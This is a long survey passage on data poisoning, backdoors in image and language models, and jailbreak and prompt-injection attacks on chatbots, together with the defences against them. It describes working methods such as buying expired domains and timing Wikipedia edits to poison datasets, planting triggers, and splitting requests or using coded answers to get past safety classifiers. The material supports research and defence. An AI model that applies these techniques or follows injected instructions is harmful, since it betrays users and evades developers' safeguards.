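An attacker can also add new examples. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. They calculated how the boundary would move if a poisoned point shifted slightly, and kept shifting the point in the direction that raised the error on validation data. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single poisoned point raised the error on handwritten digits to 15–20%.

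### Causing one chosen error

An attacker who wants a luggage scanner to label one particular bag "safe" might succeed by adding a picture of the bag with that label to the training data, but anyone checking the labels might notice. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned picture has a label that looks correct.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by feature collision. To make a network label a certain fish "dog", they started with a picture of a dog, b, and searched for a picture x that minimises

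‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the picture of the fish, f gives the activations of the network's last hidden layer, and β sets how closely x must resemble the dog. The resulting picture looks like a dog to a person, but its activations are close to those of the fish. Training the network's last layer to classify the poisoned picture as "dog" moves the decision boundary, so the nearby fish ends up on the dog side.

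They tested this on a network that already recognised photographs, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned picture among 1,801 was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The task was unusually easy to attack because the layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures, so it could fit every picture.

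Feature collision is harder when the whole network is retrained, because the early layers can change until the poisoned picture no longer resembles the target. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned pictures, or 0.1% of the training set, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to succeed up to 60% of the time.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks trained from scratch by gradient matching. Training on the target with the wrong label would move the weights in some direction, g. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures so that their combined gradient, h, points the same way. The attack minimises

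1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. If it is 0.8, a small training step on the poisoned pictures lowers the attacker's loss 80% as much as an equally long step on the mislabelled target would.

The attacker calculates these gradients on one trained network and relies on them being similar in the victim's network. In one test, ordinary random cropping and flipping of the training pictures cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When Geiping and colleagues included the same operations in the gradient calculation, the rate rose to 91.25%.

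On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the training pictures by at most 8 brightness steps made a ResNet-18 produce the attacker's chosen error in 80% of trials. The attack took less than four hours on one graphics processor. It was less reliable against a system whose design the attacker did not know. With 0.1% of the pictures poisoned and a limit of 32 steps, Google's Cloud AutoML ranked the chosen wrong label first in one of five runs.

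### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy. A dishonest trainer copies some training images, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the wrong label and trains as usual. The network learns the original task and also learns to respond to the trigger.

For handwritten digits, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. In one version, the network was trained to answer with the next digit up whenever the pixel was present, and it did so more than 99% of the time. Its error on normal digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, so the customer's check would not have revealed the attack. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data. Later attacks needed less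 poisoned data, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports 100% success against models of computer code with 1% of the data poisoned.

Gu and colleagues also trained a road-sign detector to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, which it did for about 90% of the test signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

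Retraining the network for another task did not remove the backdoor. After Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored detector of American signs on clean pictures of Swedish ones, it classified 74.9% of normal signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. They had found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. Multiplying those neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, although accuracy on normal signs also fell, to 68.3%.

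### Getting poison into public datasets

These experiments assume the attacker can already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do that. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a web domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses.

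Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that had hosted them. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the images, without serving poisoned ones. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Researchers tested data poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and leaving the captions unchanged. In 60% of trials, a model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label that the researchers intended. In a similar test, over 90% of attempts made an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe.

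Wikipedia has a different weakness. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole site. At the time of the study, a program took snapshots of the English edition twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could work out when the program would reach an article and edit it just beforehand. The edit would remain in the snapshot after volunteers corrected the live page.

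A dataset's publisher can prevent the domain attack by listing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for every picture. Downloaders then reject any picture that has changed. The publishers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But pictures also change for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed within months, so a strict check would discard over 40% of the dataset. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in a random order or waiting for volunteers to correct recent edits.

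The researchers checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain attack and found none. The only suspicious domain in the smaller dataset belonged to a company showing advertisements.

### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to measure an attacker's control over a language model's training data as a percentage, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

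Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then hundreds of random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on every size of model tested.

For the largest model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1%, which for this model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

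Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those without it. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The result removes one reason for thinking that large models are safe, but it does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is simple, and a more complex behaviour might need more examples. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

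### When clean data strengthens poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data does little to weaken the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that it can even make the poisoning work. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of the answers, which contained only numbers.

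The new model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists made for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the poison alone for as many steps had no effect.

In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. The model can link German to either one, but linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model. Ordinary questions don't contain the task, so the model doesn't answer them in German. The clean lists contain the same task without the influence of the German instruction, so the model can link German only to the name.

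Clarke and colleagues expressed this as a regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data from the same task. The constants a and c represent resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match with their experiment is not independent evidence. But the formula correctly implies that unrelated data should not raise L. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0%.

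An image classifier showed the same effect. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". After training on these and on normal examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

The language experiments used two small models and poison that the researchers made themselves. Poison can also work alone in large enough amounts, and 50,000 examples were enough for one of the models. But the results are a serious problem for anyone who checks a batch of training data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone, because the batch may appear harmless until someone mixes it with similar clean data. Anthropic also showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

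### Filtering outliers

The most obvious defence is to remove training examples that look unusual, such as those far from the average of their class. But poison can distort the average. Suppose a filter removes everything more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 1,000 points at 0 and ten poisoned points at 100, the standard deviation is about 10, so the filter removes all ten. If the attacker instead adds 112 points at 100, the mean rises to about 10 and the standard deviation to about 30. Each poisoned point is then just under three standard deviations from the mean, so the filter keeps them all.

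Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this problem on a classifier that tells 1s from 7s. They calculated that poisoning could raise the error to at most about 7% if the filter's designer knew the true centre of each class. When the filter had to estimate the centres from data that included 30% poison, an attack raised the error to 40%.

Fitting the filter to trusted data would avoid this. But Koh, Steinhardt and Liang point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) that someone with enough trusted data could train on that alone. They also designed attacks to get past several common filters, partly by placing poisoned points close together so that none looked isolated. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

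Geiping and colleagues found that filters did little better against gradient matching than removing pictures at random. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces such failures to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. Gradient matching violates this assumption because it makes only tiny changes to the pictures and leaves their labels correct.

### Spectral signatures

A backdoored picture may look normal and still produce unusual activations inside the network. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned examples:

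1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the network's internal activations for every training example and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the activations vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 examples in a class are poisoned, and the trigger shifts their activations by 10 along one direction. If each group has a variance of 1, the combined variance along that direction is

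1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75

In the other directions it is 1, so the method easily finds the right direction. The poisoned examples then score about 91 on average and the clean ones about 1.25.

Against attacks like those of Gu and colleagues, this defence often removed every poisoned example. The retrained network's error on triggered images was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

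The method works only if the trigger shifts the activations by a large amount. In the example, a shift of only 1 would give a variance of 1.05, and ordinary variation would hide the shift. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, made poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger, whose activations lay close to those of the clean images. They gave the defence the label of the class that contained the poison. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and they let the defence remove 135. For most pairs of classes it removed none of the poisoned images, although removing 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

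### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, checks a model for backdoors without its training data, using only the model and some clean images. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image. If the model has no backdoor, the patch that makes it label every image "7" should be fairly large. If it has a backdoor for "7", a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

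Suppose the patches for ten digits cover 9, 62, 65, 68, 70, 70, 72, 74, 75 and 78 pixels. The median is 70, and the median distance from it is 4.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags any patch more than two of these units below the median. The 9-pixel patch is about nine units below. The model's owner can then add the reconstructed patch to clean images and retrain the model to label them correctly.

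Neural Cleanse assumes that a single small patch works on all images. A large trigger may not stand out, and a backdoor that affects only stop signs may not produce a patch that works on every sign. In 2020, Nguyen and Tran trained models whose trigger was different for every image, and Neural Cleanse did not detect them.

### Robust aggregation in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device calculates an update to the model's weights from its own data, and the server averages the updates. The server can't inspect the training data, and a malicious device can send any update it likes. If nine phones send an update of +0.1 for a weight and a tenth sends −10, the average is −0.91.

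Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The server may take the median for each weight, which is still 0.1 in the ten-phone example, or discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another rule, called Krum, selects the one update closest to its nearest neighbours.

These rules work less well when honest updates vary a lot, as they do when users have different data. Suppose an attacker controls 20 of 100 phones, and the other 80 send updates that average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If all 20 malicious phones send −0.5, the median falls to about −0.22, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. An update of −0.5 is well within the normal range, so the server can't identify these phones from their values. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues used small, coordinated changes like these to get past Krum and other robust rules,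 lowering models' accuracy and planting backdoors.

Privacy protection makes the defence harder still. Many federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, which means it cannot calculate their median.

### Voting among separately trained models

A designer can also limit the influence of poison without trying to find it. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise during training so that no single example matters much. Geiping and colleagues found that this weakened gradient matching, but cutting the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

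Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a guarantee that covers any poisoning method. It resembles randomised smoothing, but the vote is among models trained on different data:

1. Use a fixed formula to assign each training example to one of k groups, based only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let the models vote on each new input, and return the most common answer.

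Adding or removing a training example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 70 for "cat" over "dog", and the other 20 choose other labels. The most damaging change moves a vote from "cat" to "dog", which shrinks the lead by two. After 44 additions or removals, "cat" still wins by at least 116 to 114. A 45th could tie the vote at 115 each, so the guarantee covers 45 only if "cat" wins ties. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only 22 altered examples.

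The table shows the number of additions or removals that the guarantee covers for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Training images | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

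More models allow a larger lead, but each trains on less data. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each sees about 200 images and reaches only 35% accuracy alone. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then also train on all the images without their labels. In that case, 1,000 models reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee held for at least half of the test images against up to 392 flipped labels.

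The guarantee also applies to backdoors, provided that adding the trigger to an input does not fool models trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). Otherwise the attacker could succeed by evasion alone, which this defence does not prevent.

The guarantee holds against any attack within its limit, but an attacker can exceed that limit. The CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier used 50 or more poisoned pictures, while the best guarantee for typical images covers nine added pictures. Protecting a language model's answer against 250 added documents would take at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all gave the same answer.

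*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that much larger gains may be impossible. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. For a task that needs 1,000 examples and a dataset of 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

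### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, inspecting a model cannot rule out every backdoor a dishonest trainer could have planted before handing it over. In one construction, the model checks whether tiny details of an input form a valid digital signature for the rest of it, and changes its answer if they do. Without the secret key, nobody can find such an input by querying the model in a practical amount of time.

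Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For some simple kinds of network, however, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The trainer uses clean data and the normal training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that set up the network, so filtering the data would not help.

Practical defences can still be useful despite these proofs, which assume an attacker who controls the whole training process. Someone who buys a lapsed domain controls only a few pictures and may leave detectable traces. But neither a clean result from a tool such as Neural Cleanse nor a robustness test can prove that a model is safe, because the trainer could supply a model that resists every practical attack but lets anyone with the key find an adversarial example close to any input.

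A customer who does not trust the trainer can control the training, including its random numbers, or try to remove any backdoor without finding it first. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such removal is possible when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical forms, but nobody has shown this for large neural networks in general.

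## Attacks and defences for language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), which can't be changed by small amounts the way an image's colour values can. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far apart two texts are. Adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe attacks that change characters, words or whole sentences, and note that even the definition of robustness varies between studies.

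Success is harder to define too. An image attack succeeds if the label changes, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, write the condition for success as

Judge(answer, original request) = true

The judge is usually another language model. It compares the answer with the attacker's original request, because the disguised version may not show what the attacker wanted.

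### Whether the problems have become harder

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the shift to language models has made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Researchers had not even solved the problem of small changes to images, which was easier in all three respects.

The dispute over how to define an attack on a language model starts with the perturbation budget, the limit that image researchers set on how much an attacker may change an input. They need this limit because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has changed the correct label without fooling the classifier. A chatbot's developer wants it never to give instructions for a weapon, whatever the user writes, so there is no original text to stay close to and any input could be an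 attack. Some successful attacks are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied, but nobody has a general rule for excluding them.

Attacks and defences are also harder to construct for language models than for image models. Programs are better than people at finding adversarial images, but people were still better at finding jailbreaks when Rando and colleagues wrote. Developers can't train a model against the worst inputs if they can't find them, and certificates for text guarantee robustness only when a few tokens are changed.

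The measured success rate of an attack depends on the judge, which decides whether each answer is harmful. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack that works on the model may also cause the judge to mislabel the answer. Suppose a judge recognises 90 of 100 harmful answers, and a defence uses the same judge as a filter. The filter blocks those 90, and the measured success rate is zero, although ten harmful answers got through. When one version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the test's judge.

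One counter-argument is that text gives an attacker fewer dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who can change each by at most 8/255 has up to 17 settings for each, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images. Twenty added tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow only 10¹⁰⁰ texts, and the attacker can't follow a gradient smoothly from one to the next. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes an early study that gives this some support, in which Jain and colleagues found that optimising text took so much computation that simple defences such as paraphrasing worked and attackers had difficulty adapting to them.

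But this applies only to short additions. About 760 tokens, roughly a page of text, allow as many possibilities as the image budget, and chatbots accept much longer inputs. Attackers also don't need to optimise individual tokens if they can describe a trick in plain language. Adaptive attacks have since broken the twelve defences described earlier.

Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks should be easier because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every answer right. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. But they accept that researchers could study narrower problems, such as attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the field's decision to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper either demonstrate a real vulnerability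 or study a precisely defined problem, and say which it is doing.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak comes from the model's user, while an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party whose text the model reads. The two attacks also differ in what the attacker wants and in how a tester can check for success.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | An answer that the developer forbids | An action that the user did not ask for |
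| How to check for success | A judge reads the answer | A program can often check, for example, whether an email went out |

An instruction to forward an email is harmless if it comes from the user, so a filter that looks for dangerous content may miss the same instruction in an injection. A model that refuses every dangerous request may also still follow a stranger's instructions. Success is easier to check for injections than for jailbreaks, but a realistic test needs a simulated inbox, browser or other set of tools, which takes a lot of work to build.

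### How attackers search for working text

In gradient-guided token search, the attacker adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string step by step. Each step uses the gradient to find possible token replacements, but the gradient is unreliable for text, so the attacker tests a sample of them on the model and keeps the best. The attacker needs the model's weights, and the resulting string is usually gibberish.

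Other attacks use ordinary language and need only the model's answers. A second language model can write a request, read the answer and the judge's verdict, and try again. The attacker may also train this second model by reinforcement learning. Human testers often present a request as part of an innocent task or lead up to it over several turns. Anyone can reuse their tricks as templates.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The most successful attack, which hides requests inside innocent tasks, worked 66.6% of the time on average. A multi-turn attack came second with 61.4%, probably because most training data for refusals consists of single questions. The table shows results for six of the models.

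| Model | Average success rate of the 13 attacks | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini (2024) | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 61.8% | 95.0% |

Xu and colleagues see a "qualitative leap" in the robustness of recent models, but the improvement varied by developer. Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models, was no more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Averages across attacks also understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best.

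### Attack budgets

Of 28 earlier studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 judged attacks only by their success rate. That figure means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 attempts give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

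Real attempts are rarely independent. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 86% by the tenth. The difference probably arose because some test cases were easy and in others every attempt failed. The formula therefore shows that single-attempt figures can understate the risk from repeated attempts, but testers still have to measure the success rate at the number of attempts that interests them.

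Attempts also differ in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations each attack needs, using the approximation

operations to run a model once ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

A template attack runs the target and the judge once per attempt. An attack that rewrites requests also runs the attacking model. Gradient-guided search computes a gradient and runs the target on 128 candidate texts at every step. The table compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. "Cost" is the average number of operations spent per request by the time half of the requests had succeeded.

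| Attack | Cost, 0.5B model | Cost, 7B model | Success within ten attempts, 0.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 8.2 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 99% and 94% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 trillion | 38.9 trillion | 99% and 97% |
| Gradient-guided search | 20.0 trillion | 399.7 trillion | 99% and 73% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better protected against gradient-guided search but hardly any better against templates. The success rates support this, but the computation figures exaggerate the difference. The larger model takes about 15 times as much computation to run, which explains most of the 20-fold increase in the computation needed for gradient-guided search. A template attack's computation includes running a judge model of fixed size, so the total rises less when the target is larger.

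All of these attacks need little computation. Gradient-guided search on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. As with images, an attack optimised on one model can also work on others. Text optimised on the 0.5-billion-weight model worked on 15% of requests to the larger Qwen3-8B, and further optimisation did not raise this rate.

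### Training the model itself

Refusal training starts with examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, and harmless requests that the model should answer. Developers train the model to imitate good responses to both. People or other models then compare several responses to the same request, and developers train the model to produce the kind rated higher.

Later training can weaken a model's refusals. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. Attack templates succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of harmful requests after the first stage, 67% after training on preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

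Developers can also add known attacks to the training data. This resembles adversarial training for images, except that no program reliably finds the worst texts to train on, so the protection may not extend to other attacks. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was trained on attacks in ordinary language. Attacks that used another model to rewrite prompts succeeded against it 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the standard version, but the success rate of gradient-guided search was higher, at 67% compared with 36%. Protection also varied by subject, with template attacks needing about five times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate for harassment as for cybercrime.

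Another approach works on the model's internal activations, which can change by small amounts even though tokens can't. In latent adversarial training, a program shifts the activations in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Circuit breakers instead train the model so that activations leading towards a harmful answer no longer produce a coherent one. Xu and colleagues measured such defences by the share of successful attacks they prevent:

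(success rate without the defence − success rate with it) / success rate without the defence

On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers stopped about 90% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded with one automated attack, but only 24% with a multi-turn attack. They add no tokens to the conversation and almost no delay, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack got past them every time.

Prompt injection calls for a different kind of training, because whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who gave it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and text from web pages or tools last. In training, the model sees conflicting instructions, such as a web page containing a command to reveal the user's messages, and is rewarded for ignoring the lower-ranked one. The model still receives everything as one stream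 of tokens, so the ranking is only a learned behaviour, and an unfamiliar attack may get around it.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers can use a separate classifier to check requests and answers without changing the model. They have a strong reason to add such checks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

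Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. Attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model answer in coded language that made sense only beside the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

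The new version looks at the request and answer together:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe multiplies its activations by learned weights and adds them up to give each token a score for harm.
2. The system averages the scores of recent tokens, so that one unusual token does not block an answer.
3. If the average passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also checks the exchange.
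4. The system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations.

Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position by its current averaged score z:

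weight at position t = exp(zₜ) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

If a harmless opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, they get weights of about 0.1% and 99.9%, so training barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a mistaken high score gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

Paid testers attacked four versions. In the table, a serious flaw means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

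| Version | Computation compared with the first | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last version. Finding its one serious flaw took 30 hours, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. The saving in computation is large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, so testers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some tests.

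A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries, some of them justified. The original system's developers reported in 2025 that it refused 0.38% of queries and added 23% to the cost of running the model.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 can respond to a flagged request by passing it to a less capable model and telling the user, rather than refusing.

Xu and colleagues compared five defences, and their results also favour reading activations. Hidden State Guard, which reads activations before the model answers, was tested on two models against 13 attacks. For 11 of the attacks, it prevented at least 96% of successes on both models. It prevented fewer than half for the other two, which used several turns of conversation or other languages. None of the 13 attacks was designed to defeat this defence, so these figures probably overstate its strength against an attacker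 who knows about it.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Classifiers and training both depend on a model recognising an attack. A system can instead restrict what happens after a model reads untrusted text, as Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, reads the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
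2. A second model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can only fill in the amount and account number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which values came from the invoice.
4. Before the payment, a fixed rule checks those values and may ask the user to confirm the account number.

Hidden text in the invoice can't make the assistant email private files, because the plan contains no such step. It could still supply a false account number, so the final check is necessary. The design also makes the assistant less flexible. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the planning model can't write a useful plan without reading the email.

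### Measurements on deployed models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain malicious requests. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In February 2026, it introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, against the best-defended systems. Expert hours may therefore become a less useful measure as programs take over the search for jailbreaks.

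Developers publish mostly success rates. The table shows results for prompt injection against Anthropic's models.

| Model and task | Attack budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 attempts per test environment | 8.0% of attacks, or 1.4% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
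| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

These rows can't be used to rank the models because the tasks and budgets differ. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 figures are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds could be much higher than 1.4%. The Opus 4.6 results show how much one model's results can depend on the task.

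The two results from the security firm Gray Swan are directly comparable and show progress. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of possible scenarios, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

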